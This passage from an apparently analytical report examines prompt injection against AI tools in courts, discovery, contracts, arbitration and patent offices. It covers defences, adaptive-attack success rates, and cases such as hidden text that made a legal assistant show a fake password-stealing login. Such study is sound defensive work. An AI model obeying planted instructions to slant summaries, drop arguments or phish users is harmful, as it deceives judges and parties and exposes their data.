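All the defences above try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that it will sometimes obey, and ask how to make that harmless. Their principle is that once a system has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences.

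In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan to read the calendar and then send one email to one address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the software no longer takes new steps from the model. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction can still change what the email says.

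Such limits have held up fairly well in tests, but they can reduce how much work an agent completes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a program that enforces permissions from outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and one designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the study tried only one such design. In an office-work setting, Progent cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. None of the attacks in that setting had succeeded without the defence, so it prevented none there. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

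*DefenseComposer* (2026) found an even worse trade-off between security and usefulness. With four defences combined, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks. Another combination let 0.4% of attacks through, and the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. A buyer who saw only the attack figures would choose the first combination, which is nearly unusable.

Courts should limit their tools' powers. A summarising tool does not need to send email, alter the case record or open files from other cases. Without those powers, an attacker who plants an instruction cannot use the tool to leak a sealed document from another dispute or change a deadline in the court's system.

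A tool can write a judge a summary that plays down one side's case without exceeding its permissions. Because a summarising tool takes no actions to check, it has to rely on defences that filter or modify text. *DefenseComposer* suggests that these protect less well on their own. Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average against pairs of defences that only filtered or modified text, compared with 1.7% against pairs that combined a text defence with limits or checks on actions.

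One of the designs does carry over to summaries. For a tool that screens job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each résumé to a separate run of the model, which returns only scores or fixed items such as years of experience. A résumé can still exaggerate its author's merits, but it cannot discredit other candidates. A court could likewise have the tool read each party's filing separately. An instruction in the appeal could still make the appeal look stronger in its own summary, but it could not remove the respondent's argument about a missed deadline from the summary of the answer.

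Reading each filing separately would be a real improvement, but it has two drawbacks. In the tests of models as graders, planted text had more effect when the model scored one answer than when it compared two, so a filing read alone may find it easier to slant its own summary. The court also has to combine the results, and if another model drafts from free-text summaries, a planted command in one of them could reach that model. Passing on only fixed items such as dates and amounts is safer, but they can rarely convey a legal argument.

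### When attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In adaptive testing, the attackers know how the defence works and adjust to it, and defences usually perform much worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

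*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same pattern in filters for agents. Once attacks adapted to one filter, their success rate rose from 0% to 28% with GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 99.7% of the fixed attacks with no defence, so a supplier could add a worthless filter to it and truthfully report an attack success rate near zero.

Tests on questions about documents, which are closer to a court's work, give similar results. In *MINE* (2026), an attacker who knew the new defence under test also defeated older ones. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time against a defence that reminded the model of its task, and more than 97% of the time when the documents were longer. Two other defences had low attack success rates only because they removed the text needed to answer, so the model answered just 6% and 10% of questions correctly on the shorter documents.

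The choice of model also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. All 13 were vulnerable, but success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Few litigants resemble these attackers, because litigants cannot see what the court's tool produced and risk a sanction with each attempt. Results from adaptive attacks are therefore a poor forecast of how often injections in ordinary filings will succeed. They better indicate what a well-funded party could achieve in a case worth the effort, and a court has to protect that party's opponent too.

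### Checking what comes out

The last technical safeguard is to check the output before anyone relies on it. The CNJ recommends doing this with fixed rules in software outside the model, so that a planted instruction cannot alter the check. It considers these rules much better at stopping leaks of protected information than at stopping manipulation of what the tool writes.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This worked because code can search for a known secret, but nobody can list in advance every form a slanted summary might take.

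The CNJ proposes fixed output formats to guard against manipulation. A summarising tool would fill in fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds, relevant documents, disputed points and uncertainties. A sorting tool would give its suggested category, its confidence, the material it relied on and the alternatives. Because the summary has no field for a recommendation, a verdict dictated by an injected instruction would have no obvious place to appear.

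The software would also look for phrases that belong in a ruling, such as *julgo procedente* ("I uphold the claim") or *indefiro o pedido* ("I deny the request"). If a tool that should only summarise produces one, the software blocks the output or sends it to a person for review. Review seems better, because an accurate summary of an appeal may have to quote the lower court's ruling. The rule will catch a crude instruction that makes the tool announce a winner, but not one that makes it describe one side's case badly.

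The most useful of these controls is probably to cite the document and page for every important statement. In this invented example, a wholesaler sues a restaurant over an unpaid bill, and the court's tool produces the summary below. The last column shows what a reader finds when checking the sources.

| Statement in the summary | Source given | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler delivered the goods on 3 March | Claim, p. 2 | The same date |
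| The restaurant accepts that it owes the full price | Defence, p. 6 | A denial, because the goods arrived spoiled |
| The restaurant asks the court to dismiss the claim | Defence, p. 11 | The same request |

The source requirement exposes the false admission, since anyone who opens page 6 will see that the restaurant denied the debt. But on page 8 the restaurant argued that the wholesaler sued too late, which could end the case. The summary omits that argument, so the reader has no statement or page reference to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see the same weakness in a tool that recommends products, where citations can support the reasons for choosing one product without revealing that the tool unfairly passed over another.

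Software could reduce the problem by listing the parts of each filing that the summary never cites. In the example, it would list pages 7 to 10 of the defence. It would not catch a vague mention, such as "the restaurant also raises procedural objections (p. 8)", which cites the right page without saying what the objections are.

Simple code can automatically confirm that page 6 exists or that a quotation appears there, but a person or another language model has to decide whether the page supports a paraphrase. That model would have to read the same filing, including any instruction planted in it. The CNJ accepts that output filtering is necessary but not sufficient. It recommends combining filtering with safe document intake, labelling of untrusted text, traceable sources, logs and human supervision, which it does not consider sufficient either.

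### What a supplier should demonstrate

The CNJ recommends that new contracts require, among other things, safe extraction of documents, output filtering, links between answers and sources, logs, and documentation of the system's design. A product could have all of these features and still write slanted summaries. The CNJ's note includes adaptive testing only in the most advanced of its three levels of safeguards, so a court that followed only the first two could buy a tool without seeing how it performs against a determined attacker.

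A court should ask for results as well as features, and get them before it signs:

| What the supplier should show | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Attack success for the complete product, on closed cases in the court's own language, with the defences on and off | A resistant model can make a useless filter look effective |
| Results from outside testers who know the defences and can revise their attacks, per attempt and per case | Defences that stop only the attacks on a fixed list |
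| How often summaries of altered files still contain both sides' main arguments, as judged by lawyers who don't know which files were altered | Omissions that source references and phrase filters miss |
| The quality of summaries of ordinary files, with the same defences on | Tools that resist attacks by ignoring the document |
| False alarms on ordinary filings, broken down by length and type | Suspicion that falls on parties because of how their documents look |
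| A list of everything the tool can open, change or send, and a test that tries to exceed it | Leaks and unwanted actions |
| New results after any change of model, standing instructions or filter | Updates that make the product worse |

The first four results should come from the same version and settings. Otherwise a supplier could measure security with strict defences and quality with loose ones, and the court would receive a product that matched neither set of figures.

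The court should also ask how many trials each percentage is based on. By the rule of thumb above, no successful attacks in 300 independent trials is consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. A supplier would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to support a claim of less than 0.1%. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like those tested, so the adaptive results matter more.

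The court would be sensible to choose the closed cases itself and withhold some from the supplier until the final test. A supplier that knows every test case can adjust the product until it passes them.

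## What changes when the instruction is in a contract, evidence or an arbitration file?

The sanctions described so far all involved papers that a party or lawyer had filed in court, so the judge knew whom to question. But much of a case file consists of documents such as emails and contracts, which may be years older than the dispute. Their authors may not be involved in the case, and nobody has certified their contents to the court.

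Hidden text in an old document, such as a job application, could cause trouble in a later lawsuit. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* reports that about 1% of the résumés in the study cited earlier contained hidden text, mostly invented skills and work history. Suppose a rejected applicant sues an employer for discrimination, and the employer hands over all 500 applications for the job. At that rate, about five would contain text hidden to impress a recruiter's software. The lawyers' AI tool would read it too, although those five applicants were not addressing a court and may not know about the lawsuit.

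### Documents exchanged before trial

During discovery in American civil cases, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. A large case can involve hundreds of thousands of files, so lawyers increasingly use AI to review them first. The tool marks each document as relevant or irrelevant, and people mostly read those marked relevant. A planted instruction that made the tool mark a damaging memo irrelevant could prevent anyone from reading it.

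This could happen on either side of the exchange. A company may use AI to decide which of its documents it has to hand over. If a manager had put an instruction in the memo, the tool might leave the memo out, and the company's lawyers would wrongly tell the opponent that they had produced everything required. The company could also add an instruction to the memo before handing it over, so that it formally complied but the opponent's tool skipped the document.

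Bush and Gray and Holland & Hart both tell lawyers to check discovery material for hidden text, but neither cites a case where someone found a planted instruction in it. The closest thing to an incident is a test that Lee and Wood describe. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research service vLex. When they asked Vincent for quotations from the document, it showed a fake login screen that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex has since fixed the flaw. The test did not involve a slanted summary or a real case, but it shows that an opponent's document could also endanger things outside the case.

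In discovery, the technicians who extract the documents' text for the review software are the people most likely to find planted text. Ordinary quality checks would probably miss it. Lawyers often have reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the tool marked irrelevant. If there are 200,000 of those and the reviewers read 1,500, the chance that they see one particular memo is 0.75%. With twenty such memos, the chance of seeing at least one is about 14%. Comparing the text layer with the visible page in every file, instead of reading a sample, would be a better check for hidden instructions.

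Responsibility for a hidden instruction depends on who put it there. Bush and Gray include Rule 11 among the grounds for punishing a lawyer who hides instructions in a discovery response, but Rule 11 expressly excludes discovery. Rule 26(g) applies instead. Under it, the person who signs a discovery response certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the response has no improper purpose. A judge must sanction an unjustified violation, and Rule 11's 21-day safe harbour does not apply. A lawyer who added the instruction would break Rule 26(g), and probably also the professional rule against unlawfully altering or concealing evidence.

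But the signature covers the response, not every sentence in thousands of old emails. The lawyers probably broke no rule if an employee planted the text years earlier and they had no reason to suspect it, though the company might still have to repeat its review.

Bush and Gray think that lawyers who receive documents may breach their duties of competence and supervision if they fail to screen incoming files or verify important AI output. Ward cites two 2026 decisions in which appeals courts criticised lawyers for not reporting an opponent's fabricated citations. In one, *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit was troubled "to a lesser degree" by the opposing lawyers' failure. Courts could extend this criticism to lawyers who miss planted text, but the comparison is a little unfair, because checking an opponent's citations is ordinary legal work, while finding white text in one of 200,000 emails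 requires software.

Software cannot find a hidden instruction that influenced an earlier AI output but does not appear in it. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, point out that clients and witnesses may have used AI on material before the legal team receives it. If a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction and an employee had a chatbot translate it, the lawyers might receive a distorted translation with no hidden text. Ben Ammar and Shearman suggest asking people to disclose when they have used AI on case material, and reserving the right to have someone review it afresh.

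### Contracts under review

AI tools often read a contract before there is any dispute. Suppose a company asks its tool to list the risky clauses in a supplier's draft. An instruction in the draft to treat the liability clause as standard could lead the company to sign something it would otherwise have refused. The company's lawyers might find the instruction while comparing drafts. If they don't, nobody may look for it until a dispute makes the contract evidence. Automatic screening with small classifiers is unlikely to help much, given how badly they did when Heimann and colleagues tried them on contracts.

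No court is involved at this stage, so the supplier owes no duty of candour to one. In American law, the general duty of good faith covers performing and enforcing a contract, so negotiation is left mainly to the law of fraud. A command to a machine may not be a false statement, but American contract law can treat an act meant to stop someone learning a fact as a false statement about that fact. An instruction to skip a clause comes close to such an act.

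The supplier would argue that the clause itself was in plain view, and that people who sign a contract are normally bound by terms they could have read. A court would then have to decide whether the company was entitled to rely on an AI summary. The hidden text would be strong evidence against the supplier, because it shows that someone expected the company not to read the clause carefully. A lawyer who planted it could also face discipline, because professional rules against dishonesty apply outside court too.

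The Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec argues in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* that visible wording is the greater danger in contracts. Judge Spader objected in *Elliott* that the other side could not see the hidden text and answer it. The firm replies that people can see words without scrutinising them. They skim standard phrases that call a clause balanced or customary, while a model processes those phrases along with everything else.

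The firm admits that nobody has measured this effect in contracts, and relies on experiments with other tasks. In one, by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, adding a fake reference to the worse of two answers made GPT-4 switch to it in 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, but in 40% when they were close. GPT-4 is an old model, but if the pattern holds for contracts, reassuring phrases would matter most for borderline clauses. In another experiment, GPT-5.4's sensitivity to slanted framing rose from 71% to 76% when it reasoned for longer about 100 Indian court decisions. This is weaker support than the firm suggests, because the difference could be due to chance.

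### Exhibits and expert reports

A party who attaches an old email to a motion claims that the email is genuine, not that it contains no instructions to software, and most people would not think to check for them. The court's document intake might catch such instructions if it screens attachments. Otherwise, the opponent is the most likely person to find them.

The judge would need to know when the text entered the file, and could start by comparing the exhibit with the copies that the sender and the recipient kept. If only the exhibit contains the text, somebody probably added it later, and the party who filed it should have to explain how it got there. If all the copies contain it, that party may be innocent. But a party who noticed the text and filed the exhibit without mentioning it would be harder to excuse, at least if they knew that the court's tool would read it.

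An expert report is easier to deal with because a named author signs it and the other side can question that author. In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them. Planting an instruction in a report would breach that duty even if no tool followed it. As with a petition, the signature does not prove who typed the text. It is even weaker evidence of this on a witness statement, which lawyers often draft for the witness.

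### Cleaning the copy and keeping the original

Hidden text usually has no legitimate purpose in a petition, but in evidence it may be what the case is about. Tracked changes can show that someone deleted a safety warning, and a hidden spreadsheet column may contain the real figures. Software that removes all hidden text would protect the model from some planted instructions, but it would also keep the model from reading some of the best evidence.

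Removing a hidden instruction from the original file could destroy evidence. A federal judge can dismiss a case or enter a default judgment if a party destroyed electronic evidence to deprive the other side of it. Bush and Gray recommend flattening PDFs, among other methods, to reveal hidden content. Flattening can discard a file's layers, so lawyers should flatten only a copy.

The original file should stay untouched while the model reads a cleaned copy. A digital fingerprint of the original, like the one Bicakci proposed for grant applications, lets anyone check later whether it has changed. US federal evidence rules already allow a qualified person to certify a copy as authentic by matching fingerprints. The fingerprint can't show who wrote the hidden text. It also won't match the cleaned copy, so the lawyers need a record of what the software removed.

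Somebody must still examine what was removed. If the tracked changes matter to the case, the lawyers could give them to the model separately, labelled as hidden content. That brings back part of the risk, because a comment or a deleted sentence can contain an instruction. When there are only a few dozen such passages, it is safer for a person to read them.

### Instructions meant for the other side

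Spader compared the hidden instruction in *Elliott* to secret contact with the decision-maker. The comparison doesn't apply when an instruction targets only the opponent's software, because the opponent's lawyers don't decide the case. One could argue that such an instruction is fair, because lawyers have no general duty to make their documents easy for an opponent to summarise, and an opponent who relies on an AI tool has chosen to take that risk.

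A lawyer who relies on an AI tool takes a risk, but that doesn't entitle the other side to manipulate it. Lawyers also take a risk when they rely on a junior colleague's summary, and their opponents still may not bribe the colleague. A hidden instruction is deceitful, and it can deprive a client of a proper defence. Bush and Gray consider it sanctionable to manipulate an opponent's AI review as well as the court's, and add that non-lawyers could face fraud or computer-access claims. The lawyers at Parauapebas were fined for text better suited to an opponent's tool, although the judge treated it as an attack on the court's.

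A hidden marker that only detects AI use is harder to judge. Murray found a web page with a hidden prompt that let its author track when certain AI systems read it. A lawyer might want to put a similar marker in confidential documents to find out whether the opponent was uploading them to a public chatbot in breach of a court order. That is a better reason than the one Matthew Elliott gave 404 Media. He called his instruction an audit, but he had worded it to win his motion.

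Even so, the marker would make the opponent's software do something its user had not asked for, and might reveal which documents the opposing lawyers were studying. The law generally protects their preparation from the other side. A lawyer who suspects a breach can ask the judge to order the opponent to disclose which tools they used. That is slower and warns the opponent, but it leaves the decision to the judge.

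### Instructions in plain sight

If an instruction is visible, the other side can object to it, so Spader's main reason for punishing Elliott no longer applies. A petition is already full of requests, and one could argue that a line asking AI tools to favour the claimant is just another request that the judge is free to ignore.

A visible instruction that tells a judge's AI assistant to omit or distort something is improper, even though the other side can see it. It is like a lawyer writing to a judge's clerk, with a copy to the opponent, to ask the clerk to leave the opponent's best argument out of a memo. The letter is not secret, but it is improper because it asks the clerk to mislead the judge. A request that no AI summarise the document is acceptable, as is a notice that confidential pages must stay out of public chatbots, since neither asks for a false or one-sided result.

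Where the line appears also matters. If it is on page 600 of an annex, a judge might reasonably infer that the author was counting on nobody reading it.

The reassuring contract phrases that worry Kancelaria Skarbiec may influence a model, but they are also addressed to people, and lawyers were writing them long before anyone used AI to review contracts. Banning them would prohibit much honest drafting. Companies would do better to test whether such phrases change their tool's answers.

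### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute. In July 2026, Ben Ammar and Shearman knew of no published ruling in which an arbitrator had punished prompt injection. This is weak evidence that no arbitrator has done so, because most arbitrations are confidential.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party commercial and construction disputes without live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI analyses their files and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then decides the case. The table follows the process described on the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page.

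| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The party that submitted them |
| Case summary | Summaries of the case and both sides' positions, with a timeline | Both parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
| Analysis | Summaries and then analyses of the key issues | The human arbitrator |
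| Award | A draft award | The human arbitrator |

The parties' review is a useful safeguard that most courts using AI summaries could copy. If an instruction in the claimant's file made the AI drop the respondent's argument about a missed deadline, the respondent would be most likely to notice. But the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so the human arbitrator alone would have to catch an instruction that took effect only at those stages.

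Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and normally has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies", and its *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) repeats that the human role is central. There was little experience to judge this by at first, because the system had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

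The AAA's published principles on security are general. *AI Governance at the AAA* includes a commitment to protect the integrity of data and defend against external threats, and AAA presentation slides list malicious use among the main risks of AI. In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA's technology chief, Diana Didia, describes limiting the material the models draw on and continuously monitoring their performance. The risks she names from early experiments are invented content and loss of privacy. A planted instruction is a slightly different problem because it comes from a party the AAA has invited to submit files.

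The AI Led Arbitration Rules contain no provision on hidden text, but they require parties to behave honestly. If a party breaches the AAA's standards of conduct, the AAA may refuse to continue with the case, but that would not punish a respondent who never wanted an award. The rules also let the AAA or the arbitrator decide how to handle situations they don't cover, so an arbitrator could probably disregard the document containing the hidden text or take the conduct into account when allocating costs.

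After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors. A party that discovers planted text at that stage would have to go to court. American courts can set aside an award obtained by fraud, but they usually require clear and convincing evidence, and ask whether the other side could have discovered the fraud earlier with reasonable care. A party that never checked its opponent's files for hidden text might lose on that point.

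Human involvement may also affect whether an award stands. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a legal scholar doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI. If a planted instruction shaped a draft that the arbitrator barely changed, the losing party could raise both objections.

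### What other arbitral bodies provide

Most arbitral guidance, like most court rules, concerns people's own use of AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center published the first guidelines specifically on AI in arbitration in April 2024. They apply only if the parties agree to them, the arbitrators order their use or an institution adopts them, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026).

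The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, issued a guideline in 2025 that gives arbitrators more options. According to HFW's *New Ciarb Guidelines on the Use of AI in Arbitration*, they can regulate AI use to protect the integrity of the proceedings, appoint an AI expert and act against a party that doesn't comply. Wiggin adds that arbitrators would normally leave a party's private use of AI alone unless it threatened that integrity. Like the court rules on AI use, these powers may not cover an instruction typed by hand, but arbitrators could still rely on their general power to control the proceedings.

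Arbitration has one advantage over court here because the parties can write the missing rule themselves. Ben Ammar and Shearman advise raising the matter at the first case management conference, where the arbitrators and parties plan the case. They suggest starting from Ciarb's template agreement and adding terms on document integrity, disclosure of AI use and remedies for manipulation. Those terms are much easier to agree on before anyone is suspected of manipulation.

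They also expect parties to use a corrupted AI review to resist enforcement under the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts recognise foreign arbitral awards. The argument would be stronger if the instruction had misled the arbitrators' tool. If it misled only the losing party's own tool, the arbitrators may still have given that party a fair hearing, which its lawyers failed to use.

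### Patent applications

Government agencies also decide cases from documents, and Bush and Gray discuss one, the US Patent and Trademark Office. Since January 2024, applicants have had to submit the main parts of a patent application as Word files or pay a surcharge, currently $430 for a large company. Examiners have used an AI tool since 2022 to search for similar earlier inventions. Bush and Gray cite no application found to contain a planted instruction.

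A patent examiner's search tool may not follow written commands, but hidden words in an application could still affect which earlier inventions it finds, much as invented skills in a résumé can affect a recruiter's software. The examiner also usually has no opposing lawyer to point out the problem, because an application mostly involves just the applicant and the patent office.

The penalties could be severe. Everyone who submits a paper to the office certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is true. For a violation, the office can strike the paper, end the proceeding or refer the person for discipline. Applicants also owe a duty of candour, and Bush and Gray warn that a court could later hold the patent unenforceable, which may cost the owner far more than a fine. A challenger normally has to prove that the applicant intended to deceive the office and that the office would have refused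 the patent if it had known the truth. An instruction that had no effect would seldom meet the second requirement. But in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the federal appeals court for patent cases made an exception for especially serious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit, and a judge might put concealed text in the same category.

A patent applicant may also be the victim of prompt injection. Competitors can submit earlier publications for the examiner to consider, and they have an interest in narrowing the patent. Bush and Gray therefore advise patent lawyers to read the text layer of every outside document before giving it to an AI tool.

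## Is review by a human judge enough?

People often respond to worries about prompt injection by saying that a planted instruction cannot decide a case, because a judge does. Brazil has written this idea into its rules through CNJ Resolution 615, which allows AI only to assist a judge. Costa (2026), in *Prompt Injection e Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário*, points out that the resolution also calls for human supervision at every stage of a system's life and for continuing training in the risks of automation.

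Review by a judge offers some protection. The judge may have heard the parties in person, and lawyers often make an argument more than once, so the judge may notice when a summary omits it. If an injected instruction makes a tool name the wrong winner, a judge who knows the case will probably notice.

Human review is a weaker safeguard when the judge first learns about a case through the tool. The CIJMG, in its guidance for judges in Minas Gerais, warns that the preliminary analysis a manipulated tool prepares may not match the assessment the judge would have made. The CNJ is concerned that review could become a formality without sources, logs and warnings. This risk is greatest where caseloads are high, and it also applies to reviewers who have not been trained to recognise manipulated output.

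In 2025, the STJ received about 70 new cases per judge per working day, assuming a judge works 220 days a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take a judge nearly 12 hours a day. Staff therefore have to do much of the checking, and the judge often reviews their work.

### Do judges follow the machine?

No published experiment seems to have given judges summaries altered by a planted instruction. The available studies concern tools that had not been tampered with, and many test numerical scores instead of text.

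The largest study of judges using generative AI found no sign that their decisions got worse. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Districts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly.

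These measures would probably miss a slanted summary. A judgment can be readable and well organised and still understate one side's case. Appeal rates are a better measure, since a party whose argument was left out has a reason to appeal, but one altered judgment among thousands would not show up in a district's average.

The chat logs are better evidence of how much judges defer to the tool. About a fifth of requests asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Training made judges more likely to decide first and use the tool only to write up their reasons. A planted instruction is unlikely to change a decision the judge made before opening the tool.

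Training also moved judges away from open legal questions and towards editing and summarising. This makes sense as a protection against invented law, which is hard to check. But it could increase exposure to prompt injection, because a request to summarise a petition includes text from a litigant, while a general question about the law does not.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested summaries more directly, but on 206 law students instead of judges. The students assessed legal complaints with or without a one-sentence AI summary and AI highlighting. The summaries made no measurable difference to the speed or quality of their work. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. However, the students had the complaint in front of them, while a busy judge may never open it, and nobody had tampered with the summaries.

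In an earlier test that Nielsen and colleagues describe, highlighting cut the time two legally trained employees needed to check an AI summary from 148 to 83 seconds, and they said they trusted the summaries more. But the same model produced both the summary and the highlighting. If a planted instruction steered the model away from a passage, the model might also leave that passage unhighlighted, and a judge who was checking faster and trusting the summary more would miss it.

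Most of the research on real judges concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. In one study described in the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but they might have made many of those decisions without the score. If they would have reached the recommended result in 65% of cases anyway, the score changed about five decisions in a hundred. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, also measures automation bias by the rate of agreement, so its figures need the same caution.

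Trials with a control group avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Nielsen and colleagues describe two. In Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results from a 30-month trial showed that a pretrial risk score had little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, the same score led judges to choose both lenient and harsh conditions more often. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the way a trial presents advice affects how much attention judges pay, which may explain part of such differences.

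Judges also overrule these tools often, and some do so well. *Man and machine* cites a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not consider. But overruling a tool does not always improve decisions. In Virginia, judges departed from risk scores by treating young defendants more leniently and Black defendants more severely.

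The study of 62 judges is the most relevant to planted instructions. The best judges in it corrected the algorithm because they had information about the case that it lacked. A judge who relies on a summary loses that advantage because almost everything the judge knows about the filing comes from the tool. Evidence that judges resist a bad score is therefore a poor reason to assume they would notice a bad summary.

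### Errors that a careful reader cannot see

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what the reviewer reads.

| Effect of a planted instruction | Reading only the summary | Opening the pages it cites | Reading the full file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summarising tool announces a winner | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The summary reports an admission that nobody made | Visible only if it conflicts with something else | Visible | Visible |
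| The summary leaves out an argument | Not visible | Usually not visible | Visible |
| The summary makes a strong argument sound weak | Not visible | Sometimes visible | Usually visible |
| A search leaves out an unfavourable precedent | Not visible | Not visible | Visible only if a party cited it |
| A sorting tool marks the case as urgent | Not visible | Not visible | Visible if nothing in the file supports it |

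Source references can help a judge catch the false admission, but not the omitted argument that Schlegel imagined in a first-pass summary. Even reading the whole file may not reveal a missing precedent, so someone has to repeat the search by other means.

Reading the full file would solve most of these problems, but courts often buy these tools to avoid that reading. Rodriguez (2026), a US federal judge, tested generative AI on a trial over a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. At two minutes a page, the transcript alone would take about 167 hours to read, or about four working weeks.

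The parties would notice a missing argument much faster, but courts seldom show them what their tools produce.

### The right to answer

A party normally has the right to answer whatever its opponent puts before the judge. Holland & Hart point out that the other side can't see, evaluate or answer a hidden instruction, and can't assume it will know when AI reads a filing. Careful review by the judge does not fully make up for this, because even a judge who notices a slanted summary may not know how the other party would have responded.

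Parties have never seen everything that influences a judge. In many courts, a clerk writes a confidential memo about the case, and the memo may be wrong or one-sided. The parties accept this because the clerk works for the judge and neither side can tell the clerk what to write. A successful prompt injection is different because it in effect lets one side write part of what the AI tool gives the judge.

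Ramos Neto and colleagues say that the opponent in a Brazilian case usually doesn't know which system the court uses, at what stage, with how much autonomy, on what data or under what standing instructions. They compare this with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company behind it kept its method secret. The opponent of someone who plants an instruction is arguably worse off than Loomis, who at least knew that the score existed and could argue that the judge should give it little weight.

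The certificate that the CNJ recommends adding to the case file lets the opponent check whether its own arguments reached the judge. It doesn't help with instructions that the system missed. To check for those, the opponent needs to know that an AI tool was used.

### How much should a court disclose?

Judges have good reasons to keep their deliberations private. They need to be free to try an argument in a draft and abandon it, and a losing party would readily litigate over discarded paragraphs. But these reasons apply much more strongly to some information about AI than to other information.

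A public list of a court's tools and their tasks reveals nothing about how a judge thought about a particular case. A notice that a tool summarised the filings reveals slightly more, but no more than a notice that a clerk read them. Both disclosures seem easy to justify. But a draft ruling is part of the judge's deliberation, and the judge should be able to keep it confidential even if a model wrote the first version.

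A summary of the parties' positions falls in between. If it only reports what each side argued, letting the parties correct it exposes little of the judge's thinking. The American Arbitration Association already does this with its AI Arbitrator. The procedure causes delay, and the parties may use their comments to reargue the case. A court could limit comments to a short list of omissions and errors with page numbers, and use the procedure only when the judge relied on the summary instead of reading the filings.

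Disclosure could also help attackers, since a firm that knows which model a court uses can test hidden paragraphs on it. That risk is a good reason to withhold the exact version, standing instructions and detection rules from the public, though an independent auditor should still have access to them. It is a weaker reason to hide that a court uses AI, since uncertainty about this did not deter Matthew Elliott in Connecticut.

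A court can disclose only the AI use it knows about. According to Lawfare, American judges interested in the most advanced models can abstain, experiment through personal accounts on consumer terms, or rely on products built into legal research services. A judge who uses a personal account may leave the court with no record of it.

Use of this kind is still limited among US federal judges, by their own account. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 15.5% of respondents had used AI to review documents, 7.3% to summarise text or audio, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". The survey had 112 respondents, according to PYMNTS, so the last figure represents about two judges. Some judges may have been reluctant to admit such use. Disclosure rules would therefore have to start by requiring judges and staff to record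 when they put a filing into a model.

### When a ruling may have been affected

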